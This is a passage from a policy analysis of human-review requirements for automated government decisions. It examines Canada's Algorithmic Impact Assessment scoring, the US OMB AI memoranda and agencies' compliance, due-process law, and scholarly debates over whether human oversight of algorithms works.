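The department completes the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system. It does so again before launch, to check that the answers fit what it actually built. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The calculation has four steps:

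1. Add up the points for risk. The answers about data can contribute up to 55 points, the impact on people 52, the project 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15 and the type of decision 8. The total is the raw impact score, with a maximum of 169.
2. Add up the points for mitigation, with a maximum of 77. Departments earn these by consulting people and by taking measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy.
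3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which takes 62 points, deduct 15% from the raw impact score. Otherwise deduct nothing.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is level I, 26–50% is level II, 51–75% is level III and anything higher is level IV.

Suppose a department plans to use software to decide claims for a disability benefit, and the department's answers give a raw score of 90, or 53% of the maximum of 169. That puts the system at level III, where a human must make each final decision. But the department also has 65 mitigation points, or 84% of the maximum, so it can deduct 15% from the raw score. This lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, and puts the system at level II, where the software may decide claims alone. With only 61 mitigation points, the department would have got no deduction, and its officers would still have to make the final decisions.

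Any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 can drop from level III to level II in this way. The department then no longer has to have an official look at an unusual case before the decision takes effect. The measures that earn the deduction are worthwhile, and some, such as audit trails and a good recourse process, help people who receive a wrong decision, but they do not replace that review.

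Oddly, the weights can also keep a system at level II even if it gets the maximum score for both its impact on people and its type of decision. Those scores add up to 60 points, or 36% of the total, and the system needs another 27 from its answers about the project, the system, the algorithm and the data to reach level III. Most serious systems will probably get those points because they tend to use sensitive personal data, but the level still depends as much on the data as on the decision's effect on people.

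This fits poorly with the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which defines the levels entirely by the decision's effect on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and on ecosystems. Level I decisions have little or no impact, usually reversible and brief, while level IV decisions have a very high impact that is often irreversible and perpetual. In the fourth review, the Secretariat proposed adding the risks of the context and the data to the descriptions to bring them closer to the scoring.

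The tool also instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for measures it cannot show. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about its own system may end up with a lower impact level than one that has investigated its system.

### What each level requires

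Appendix C of the directive lists the duties that come with each level. The table shows the main ones in the 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Typical effect of the decision | Final decision | Peer review | Special approval before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | Software may make it | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | Software may make it | At least one expert | None |
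| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | A human must make it | At least one expert | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | A human must make it | At least two experts | Treasury Board |

The step from level II to level III matters most for human review. At levels I and II, software can refuse a benefit without any official having seen the claim. At levels III and IV, the process must also have specific points at which a human intervenes. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft the Secretariat released for consultation, keeps this division but describes the human role more fully. Humans would review the software's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness at levels III and IV, and would be able to override them at all four levels.

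These rules cover only part of what meaningful human involvement requires. The draft gives reviewers the authority to override, and both versions require training, with stricter requirements at the higher levels. Neither specifies how much time an officer should have for a case or whether to form a view before seeing the output. A department could therefore meet the rule for level III with an officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, as long as the officer formally makes the decision.

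Other duties help the person affected find out what happened. Departments must give notice in plain language that software will make or assist the decision. The 2023 text requires this at level II and above, and the draft would extend it to level I. Departments must also publish a general explanation of how each system works. Under the draft, a person refused a benefit or service by a process at level II or above would also get an individual explanation of the main factors behind the output and how officers used it. The explanation of how officers used the output could help someone who suspects rubber-stamping, because it would commit the department to an account of what its officer did.

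Departments must also tell people how they can challenge a decision, whatever the impact level. The 2023 text covers only existing options, so it creates no new appeal and no right to have a human reconsider the case. The draft would require recourse to be timely, effective and easy to access. The UK's Article 22C goes further for solely automated decisions by guaranteeing human intervention to anyone who asks.

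### What the fourth review changed

The fourth review was mostly about getting departments to comply. The first proposal in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation slide deck, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), is that a senior official in each department, normally an assistant deputy minister, should approve the impact assessment before publication. That official would also approve a summary of how the system complies with the directive and send it to the Secretariat before the system launches. The Secretariat would publish an annual summary of what departments reported.

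The 2026 instructions for the assessment tool require departments to approve their assessments. They also cite a subsection on reporting, 6.5.2, that is not in the directive's 2023 text, so the proposals on approval and reporting both appear to have become part of the directive. These proposals give the Secretariat a named person to contact if an assessment turns out to be wrong.

The proposal most relevant to human review was to require departments to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use those records to find and correct problems. A department that recorded its overrides could produce the kind of figure that was missing from reports of the Austrian job-seeker case. The proposal did not include the rechecks needed to calculate a catch rate.

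The Secretariat also proposed to widen the directive by ending its exclusion of bodies that report to Parliament, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner. It proposed to loosen the directive in one respect, by dropping the requirement that departments release the source code of government-owned software. Its reason was that no other federal policy still required this.

### Visa applications and the Federal Court

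Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses software to sort visitor visa applications from people outside the country. The system's impact assessment has been on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* since January 2022, and the department revised the entry in January 2025. The software identifies routine applications and can determine, without an officer, that these applicants meet the eligibility requirements. An officer then checks whether anything else, such as a criminal record, makes the applicant inadmissible, and makes the final decision. Officers assess the remaining applications in full. The software does not refuse applications or recommend refusal.

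The department placed the system at level II, so the directive would have let the department automate refusals too. It chose to automate only a favourable step, which protects applicants from being turned down by software alone. This does less for applicants whose cases the software does not treat as routine, since they have to wait for a full assessment that others skip.

People who are refused a visitor visa or a work permit cannot appeal, but they can ask the Federal Court for permission to bring a judicial review. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian man challenged the refusal of a work permit for a business he planned to start in Canada. The immigration department had used Chinook, a tool that displays application information in a spreadsheet and helps officers write their reasons. He argued that a decision made with Chinook could not be reasonable until the department explained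 how it affected outcomes.

The judge dismissed the case. He accepted that software had assembled some of the input but found that a visa officer had made the decision. The court's task was to ask whether that decision was reasonable on the record, and the use of artificial intelligence did not change the test. (The department maintains that Chinook contains no artificial intelligence.)

The ruling gives applicants some protection, because a court can set aside a refusal whose reasons do not fit the evidence, whether a person or software drafted them. But it makes rubber-stamping hard to challenge, because an officer who approves plausible reasons without opening the file leaves much the same record as one who reads everything. Unlike the Amsterdam court in the Uber case, the judge in *Haghshenas* did not ask what the officer had contributed. The judge required only that an officer had made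 the decision and that the decision was reasonable.

The directive is broader than the court's view, since it can cover software that presents information to an officer. But Chinook dates from 2018, so the directive applies to it only if the department has significantly modified it since April 2020.

### Compliance and self-assessment

Canadian agencies had published 22 impact assessments by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group. More have followed, including one on facial recognition for passports, published on the *Open Government Portal* in August 2025. It is unclear how many systems have reached level III or IV, where the directive requires a human to make the decision, so it is difficult to say whether that requirement covers a large part of federal decision-making or hardly any.

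The number of missing assessments is also hard to estimate. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a public list of more than 400 systems at 42 institutions. The list includes early experiments and many tools that play no part in decisions about people, so dividing 22 by 400 would not give a compliance rate. There is some sign of a shortfall, though. Scassa observes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are supposed to be on the government's portal "(and some are)".

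The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer both oversees compliance and helps departments answer the questionnaire. No independent regulator enforces the directive. The Treasury Board can impose consequences under the Financial Administration Act, which governs how the government manages its money and staff, but an applicant has no comparable way to make a department follow the policy. The directive also requires departments to publish information on how effective their systems are. In the winter of 2024–25, more than five years after the directive's launch, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page for civil servants, still listed guidance on this requirement as "upcoming".

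The obvious objection is that departments score themselves. A department that wants to save officers' time has a reason to score at level II, and its own answers determine the level. It can get there without lying, by giving a few generous answers about mitigation or answering "unknown" to a few questions about risk.

Peer review is the main check on a department's chosen impact level before launch. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers start by comparing the department's answers with the available evidence to confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they are supposed to pause until the department has resolved them. But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide treats as a possible conflict of interest. Systems at level I need no peer review, so a department that wrongly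 scores its system at that level avoids the reviewers most likely to notice the error.

Departments have to publish the results, so journalists, lawyers and researchers can challenge a score that looks too low. This can work to a degree, as with the visa system, where anyone can read the assessment and dispute the rating. But outsiders can hardly dispute an assessment that a department never published, or a department's private conclusion that the directive doesn't apply.

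The published information may not give challengers what they need, either. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) coded all 409 entries in the new register for how they described the algorithm, the bureaucratic procedure around it and the discretion that staff exercise. The entries were informative about technical capabilities but systematically obscured the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that the systems depend on. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability". Their finding suggests that publication tells outsiders little about human review unless the form includes specific questions about it. The study did not examine the impact assessments, which contain many more questions, so it does not show that they have the same gaps.

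The register could still make self-assessment harder to abuse. Until November 2025, outsiders had no government-wide list to compare with the published assessments, but now they can look for systems that seem to affect people's rights but have no assessment. Scassa recommended linking each entry to its assessment, which would make missing assessments easy to spot. Between January and March 2026, the Secretariat asked the public how to improve the register, according to the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, and planned to report on the responses in the autumn.

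## The US federal memoranda on rights-impacting and high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies' spending and management, also sets their rules on AI. On 28 March 2024 it issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), which required agencies to take minimum precautions with AI that affects people's rights or safety. On 3 April 2025 it replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which promotes faster adoption of AI but keeps many of the same precautions. Unlike Canada's directive at levels III and IV, neither memorandum requires a human to make the final decision.

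### The trigger

Under both memoranda, the precautions apply when an AI system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. Neither memorandum defines that phrase. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis, so an official's judgement and the system's score could both qualify.

M-24-10 had two categories, rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI, and applied some duties only to rights-impacting AI. That category covered decisions about a specific person or entity that affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. M-25-21 merges the two categories into high-impact AI, which also covers health, infrastructure and valuable government property.

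Each memorandum also lists purposes for which AI is presumed to fall into the category. Both lists include risk assessments in policing, bail and parole, immigration screening, decisions on government benefits, fraud detection, and federal hiring and firing. M-25-21 drops several purposes that M-24-10 listed, such as child protection and custody, detecting student cheating, screening tenants, choosing whom to audit, and reading people's emotions. AI for those purposes can still be high-impact if it meets the definition, but it is no longer presumed to be.

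The presumption's wording also changed, from AI used to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity in Young's version to AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision in a listed category in Vought's. On a literal reading, the new presumption applies only after an agency has found that its system meets the main part of the definition, so it adds little. In practice, agencies have tended to presume that everything in a listed category is high-impact, and then to argue that a particular system is not a principal basis for any decision.

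M-24-10 would have presumed a tool like the UK's fraud model for benefit advances to be rights-impacting, because the model clearly influences who gets refused. Under M-25-21, an agency could argue that it bases each refusal on the employee's examination rather than on the model's flag.

M-25-21 also makes it easier to take a system out of the category. M-24-10 required the agency's chief AI officer to make that determination personally, after a documented risk assessment, and to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency sends the determination to OMB on request. Agencies must still publish a summary of each determination with its justification.

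### What agencies owe the people affected

| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training | Periodic and specific to the system; must combat problems "such as automation bias" | Periodic and specific to the system; must cover interpreting outputs and managing "associated risks" |
| Human oversight | Identify the decisions that AI may not make without additional oversight | Ensure oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" |
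| Fail-safe | Required when a human cannot step in immediately | Required "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices" |
| Notice of an adverse decision involving AI | Required for rights-impacting AI | None |
| Human review and appeal | Timely human consideration "where practicable", and a remedy "if appropriate" | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" |
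| Opting out in favour of a human | Required for rights-impacting AI where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, "when possible" |

M-24-10 defined automation bias and required agencies to train operators against it, but M-25-21 does not mention the term. An agency can still treat automation bias as one of the "associated risks" in the new training requirement, but it could probably also meet that requirement with a course on how to use the software.

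M-25-21 dropped the most specific part of the human oversight duty in M-24-10, which required each agency to review its uses of AI and identify the decisions that the software could not make without a human. An outsider could have asked for the result and disputed it. M-25-21 lets each agency judge what oversight is suitable. Neither memorandum specifies how much time reviewers should have for a case, or whether they should look at the evidence before the software's output.

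The right to appeal changed less than the other duties, because M-24-10 had already qualified it. M-25-21 extends the right to all high-impact AI, not only the rights-impacting kind, but drops two requirements that had supported it. Under M-24-10, agencies had to tell people when AI had led to an adverse decision about them, and agencies that could not offer an appeal had to create some other form of human oversight. Someone whose benefit stops will normally still be told under other rules, but may never learn that AI played a part and so may not think to question it.

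The opt-out was the duty most likely to burden agencies, because they would have had to keep a human alternative running. Even in 2024, it did not apply to AI used solely to detect or investigate fraud, and a chief AI officer could waive it if the human alternative would be less fair or would cause the agency undue hardship. M-25-21 keeps the opt-out only for people who interact with a pilot program.

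### How a system can escape the duties

M-25-21 states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. This avoids the incentive Article 22 creates to add a nominal human reviewer. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a process in a listed category without being high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. The dispute is therefore about how far the decision rested on the output rather than whether a human took part. The Court of Justice asked a similar question in SCHUFA, but here the agency answers it for itself.

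The memorandum requires human review and appeal for systems that remain high-impact only "when appropriate", and gives no criteria for when that is. An agency can extend an existing appeals process to cover decisions made with AI, which is sensible if the process works. An agency without an appeals process could interpret "when appropriate" to mean that it doesn't need one.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum precautions if they are of "limited scale and duration", the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, people can opt in and out where possible, and the agency applies the precautions where practicable. There is no maximum number of people or months for a pilot. The chief AI officer can also waive any precaution for a specific system, on the ground that it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The same officer is also responsible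 for promoting AI within the agency. The officer cannot delegate the waiver power, and must recertify each waiver annually and report it to OMB within 30 days. Some agencies apply a stricter test. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

Finally, the definition of AI, like the one in M-24-10, leaves out systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". Both memoranda cover a simple statistical model that learned from past cases, since neither allows a system to be excluded for being too simple, but they do not cover a program in which staff have coded the eligibility rules for a benefit. If somebody codes one rule wrongly, such a program can refuse thousands of people, and neither memorandum would entitle them to a human review. Canada's directive covers some programs of this kind.

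### The deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to document the minimum precautions. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply. FedScoop, a trade news site, contacted 28 agencies about the deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compares their answers with their inventories, the public lists of AI uses that most agencies must update every year.

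| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use and reported no active uses that failed the requirements |
| State | Retired one of three high-impact uses; gave no information about an appeal process for the other two |
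| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements |
| NASA | Said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed its independent review as incomplete |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
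| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no update and did not respond |

Veterans Affairs has the strongest documented record. Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services*, describes an inventory that ranges from clinical tools to systems that help process benefits. The 90 uses include software that helps doctors read colonoscopies and breast exams, so that total does not measure how many administrative decisions are reviewed. The entries are also self-reported, and they record that the department has training and an appeal process but not how often its staff correct the software.

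An agency can have a legitimate reason to reclassify a system. The Energy Department's two systems were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant would probably not normally be a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights. The State Department's missing information is more troubling, because it accepted that its two systems were high-impact but published nothing about how anyone could appeal.

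FedScoop found very few waivers. The Department of Energy had one, which excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have little need for waivers because they can reclassify a system instead. A waiver lifts only the precautions it names and must be recertified every year, whereas a finding that a system is not high-impact lifts all the precautions.

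Agencies classify their AI uses so differently that they can't all be applying the definition of high-impact in the same way, even allowing for their different work. High-impact uses made up 59% of the 2025 inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Health and Human Services (HHS) had two among nearly 450. It had presumed 13 others to be high-impact and then determined that they were not. One of these extracts information from reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. What appears to be an earlier version also recommended which reports staff should read first. The new entry does not mention this function, and if the department has dropped it, the lower rating is easier to defend.

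HHS did not presume that a planned system for nursing scholarships was high-impact, though it would read applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring". Although an official might well make the final award, a low first score could determine whether an essay gets a careful reading. The inventory contains no explanation of why the system's output would not then be a principal basis for the award.

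### Homeland Security's late update

FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reports that in January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as "presumed high-impact but determined not". The department thus exempted nearly half of these 97 uses. For most of the 46, the reason it gave was that the software only supported a decision. One of them helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants, and the department described its output as only standardised address data.

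Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people by face or fingerprint, was on the high-impact list. Agents began using it in May 2025. Eight months later, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not finished the impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or established a way for people to contest a match. M-25-21 allowed this because its deadline had not yet passed.

The department updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline, and filled in most of the missing entries. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* also found changes that removed information. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity-checking tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased its entries on safeguards. ICE moved a tool that reads licence plates back to pilot status, although it had been operational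 since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, so the change would need explaining if the tool was still in general use.

Some changes went the other way. The department reclassified one airport-security tool as high-impact, though it marked the tool's appeal process as not applicable. It also retired a system that ICE had used since 2019 to score how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. The inventory doesn't establish whether the deadline led to the retirement.

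FedScoop quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, as observing that an entry contains less information once the department lowers a system's rating. The downgrade is the step that most needs explaining, because it removes everything else an outsider could check.

### Hiring, loans and the meaning of "principal basis"

In August 2026 the government's personnel office, OPM, tried to settle what "principal basis" means in hiring. OPM believed that agencies were holding back from AI because they read the high-impact standard too cautiously, and it complained in its blog post *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that filling a federal job takes 87 days on average. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), advised agencies that software that screens résumés or scores candidates is generally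 not high-impact if an official independently reviews the record and justifies the decision on the basis of that record.

The guidance is stricter than that conclusion suggests, and it describes rubber-stamping better than either OMB memorandum does. To keep a system out of the high-impact category, the official's own judgement must supply the justification, and formal approval of the software's output is not enough. The agency must treat the system as high-impact if officials approve outputs without examining the underlying record, or if their written reasons only restate the software's. The official should be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. A model form attached to the guidance commits agencies to reconsider if an audit shows that the review is not working as described.

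But the guidance works much like Article 22, in that an agency whose officials review each case properly no longer has to follow M-25-21's rules on testing the software, assessing its impact or monitoring it for harm. (Other hiring law still applies, and Kupor calls for enough sampling to establish that the software is accurate.) In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, broadly welcomed the guidance but objected that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still be exempt from these rules. The objection is strongest for summaries and match scores. An official who reads the whole file after seeing the software's summary may believe their judgement is independent even if the summary influenced it, and their written reasons would not show that influence.

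FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in late September that the Small Business Administration's inspector general and managers disagreed about whether a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact. The inspector general thought it was. The managers thought it wasn't, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent, and the agency had left the pilot out of its inventory. M-25-21 lists both loans and fraud detection among the purposes it presumes to be high-impact, so the inspector general seems to have the better reading unless the flags carry little weight. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

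The SBA had published its first inventory only in March 2026. Its officials told the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, that they could not determine why there had been none before. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns that M-25-21 leaves agencies to build their own safeguards and that smaller agencies may lack the money and technical staff to do so.

### A memorandum, the Constitution and a state law

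OMB's memoranda bind agencies because agencies answer to the president. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance, and another statute requires the inventories. But OMB sets the details of human review and can rewrite them without a vote in Congress, which is a serious weakness if they are meant to restrain the executive. Both memoranda also state in a footnote that they create no rights or obligations for the public, so if an agency refused someone a promised review, that person would have great difficulty getting a court to enforce the promise.

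The Constitution gives some people a firmer claim. Federal and state governments may not take a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats an existing entitlement to benefits as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required officials to hold a hearing before they cut off welfare payments, with an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons based on the evidence. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) made the required procedure depend on three things:

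- how much the person stands to lose;
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

In that case the Court let the government stop disability benefits before a full hearing, as long as one was available afterwards.

This test applies whether or not a system counts as AI. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho held that the state's formula for setting the care budgets of disabled people was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Claimants whom Michigan's unemployment agency had accused of fraud could also bring due process claims against officials. But the test does not guarantee a human reviewer for every automated decision. If reviewers rarely catch errors, a government could argue that adding one has little "probable value". Protection is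 also uneven. The Supreme Court has not settled whether people applying for a benefit have the same protection as those already receiving it. Job applicants usually have no property interest in the job, and people seeking visas from abroad have very little protection.

State law matters because states run much of the American benefits system, including unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The OMB memoranda cover only federal agencies, and Young's memorandum did not require them to make the precautions a condition of federal funding.

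In December 2024, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government). Unlike the federal memoranda, the act as signed barred state agencies from using automated systems without continuing and meaningful human review, both in delivering public benefits and in other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. Reviewers had to understand the system's limits, be trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions. Agencies also had to assess each system's impact at least every two years.

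An amendment in February 2025 turned the act largely into a disclosure law. The act now provides for a public inventory of the state's AI systems and disclosure of the automated tools that agencies use in employment decisions, and it protects state employees from losing their positions to AI. The amendment appears to have removed the general requirement of human review. Such a reversal is not unusual in New York, where governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. The original version lasted about two months, compared with a year for M-24-10, although a statute is normally harder to change than a memorandum.

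## Three views of what human review achieves

Scholars disagree about what human review is for and whether it works. Some see it as a safeguard the state owes people whenever it makes an important decision about them. Others think rules requiring review mainly make governments more comfortable with bad software. A third group thinks the state owes people a good decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

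### Review as a necessary safeguard

One argument for human review appeals to individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can serve individual justice. Software trained on past cases groups a new claimant with the people she resembles in the records. If something important about her situation never came up before, or nobody recorded it, the software can't take it into account.

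Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide whether to stop paying people who miss appointments. In its records, people who missed two in a row without phoning had usually found a job. One claimant missed two because she was in hospital with her dying father. The office could add a field for sick relatives, but the next claimant will have a different reason, and someone still has to judge whether it is good enough. Records of the excuses officials accepted in the past can't establish whether officials should accept the new one.

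Language models weaken part of this argument, because they can find the hospital visit in the claimant's letter even if the form has no field for it. An official must still decide whether her excuse is good enough, unless we are willing to accept a model's answer to a moral question.

Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts the law's traditional effort to evaluate the individual carefully with predictive algorithms, whose authority comes from patterns in a whole population. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging data-driven rules by how individualised and uncertain they are and how much harm they could do. This test applies to the rule itself, so a good enough rule might pass it without any human involvement.

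Individual justice matters most where the law leaves room for judgement. It matters little when a decision depends only on a fact, such as whether someone has turned 18. It can also conflict with consistency, since two conscientious officials may reach different results for claimants in the same position.

A second argument starts from dignity. Huq (2020) rejects it in *A Right to a Human Decision* but describes its background, including Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on dignity to strike down a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane, because doing so would treat people as objects and deprive them of their rights. Losing a benefit is much less drastic, but someone could make a similar complaint if the state acts on her score without anyone considering her as a person.

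The right to be heard matters for moral and practical reasons. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, whom Huq quotes, holds that people need to explain and justify what they do, and that denying them the chance denies their self-worth. The practical reason is that claimants know things the office doesn't. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious employee looked into it. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, object that recent US proposals focus largely on checking systems as a whole, often in advance, and want individuals to have a right to contest decisions as well, modelled on due process.

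The third view is that someone must answer for the decision. The people who choose the data and design the software do so long before the claimant applies and know nothing about her. An official who decides her case can be asked for reasons, and a superior can correct or discipline that official. Citron and Calo's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) traces the legitimacy of government agencies to their expertise, discretion and ability to adapt to circumstances, which an agency may lose if it hands its decisions to software.

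These arguments have some influence on practice. The *Phase One Report* (2025) from the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits lists "Prioritize human decision making in disability determinations" as one of its four principles for the US Social Security system. Shany (2023) considers whether a right to a human decision can be justified as earlier human rights were, by moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

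All four arguments hold only if the official actually considers the case, so people who defend review on these grounds have as much reason as its critics to object to rubber-stamping.

### Review rules as false assurance

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, attacks the assumption that people are able to oversee algorithms. Green gathered 41 policy documents from around the world by searching legislation, academic literature and news reports. Of these, 23 are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten concern controversial American tools that estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend or that a child will have to be removed from home. Green sorts them by the kind of oversight they require:

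| Kind of oversight | Documents | Examples | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by software | 20 | GDPR Article 22; laws in Kenya and Brazil | Most high-stakes systems already involve a human, and an agency can add a nominal one to escape the rule |
| Preserve human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive; court rulings on sentencing | People are bad at judging when to override software |
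| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition; guidance from the UK's data protection regulator | There is no standard for what counts, and the usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

Green's sample of the world's policies isn't random. All ten documents on the American risk tools fall into the discretion group, so the group's size partly reflects Green's decision to look closely at those tools.

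Many policies that restrict solely automated decisions also let people request human intervention afterwards. Green objects that many people won't know how to request it, and that human reviewers may be bad at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

Under the policies that require meaningful input, reviewers must generally be able to override the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already override the software, but tend to do it badly. Green also argues that explanations can make people trust a wrong output more, and that telling people not to rely on software doesn't stop them, even after training. These claims rest on evidence, much of it from experiments, and need testing.

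Green also gives a more general reason to expect failure, from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. An office typically adopts software because it predicts better than the staff do. The office then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

This argument is strong if the reviewer has only the information the software used, but weaker if the reviewer knows more, as Austria's job advisers did from their interviews. A caseworker may be much worse than the software at forecasting who will find a job, but still notice that it has mixed up two people with the same name.

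Green also finds some of the policies incoherent. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so judges have no reason to use them if they may never change one.

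Green's second main claim is that ineffective review does harm by legitimising software that the government should not be using. If a legislature doesn't trust a system to decide without frequent human correction, it should have the system improved or stop its use. A promise of human oversight lets the legislature approve the system anyway.

It also allows an agency to defend its software in two incompatible ways. Austria's employment service praised its system as objective and precise, but when people criticised the system, the service called it just a "second opinion" for the adviser. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. His department disciplined the detective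 and the commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the detective because they had put such a system into use.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which draws on accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Elish describes how the human operator nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

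Elish's idea is a serious problem for the argument that somebody must answer for each decision. It is fair to hold an official responsible only for what she could have done differently. If her managers give her 200 files a day and no access to the evidence, the public can blame her because she signed the decision, but can't tell from her signature who caused the mistake. Review can provide real accountability only if officials have the time and authority to disagree with the system and their managers remain answerable for it.

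Green would object to these policies even if reviewers were excellent. Some uses of software might be unjust however accurate the software is, and good reviewers would make those uses harder to oppose. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, often object to the surveillance itself as well as to the false matches.

Green does not conclude that governments should remove the humans or ban all algorithms. The alternative, which Green calls institutional oversight, puts the burden on the agency before it starts using a system:

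1. The agency checks whether the use is one that no government should allow. If so, it may not use the algorithm, with or without a reviewer.
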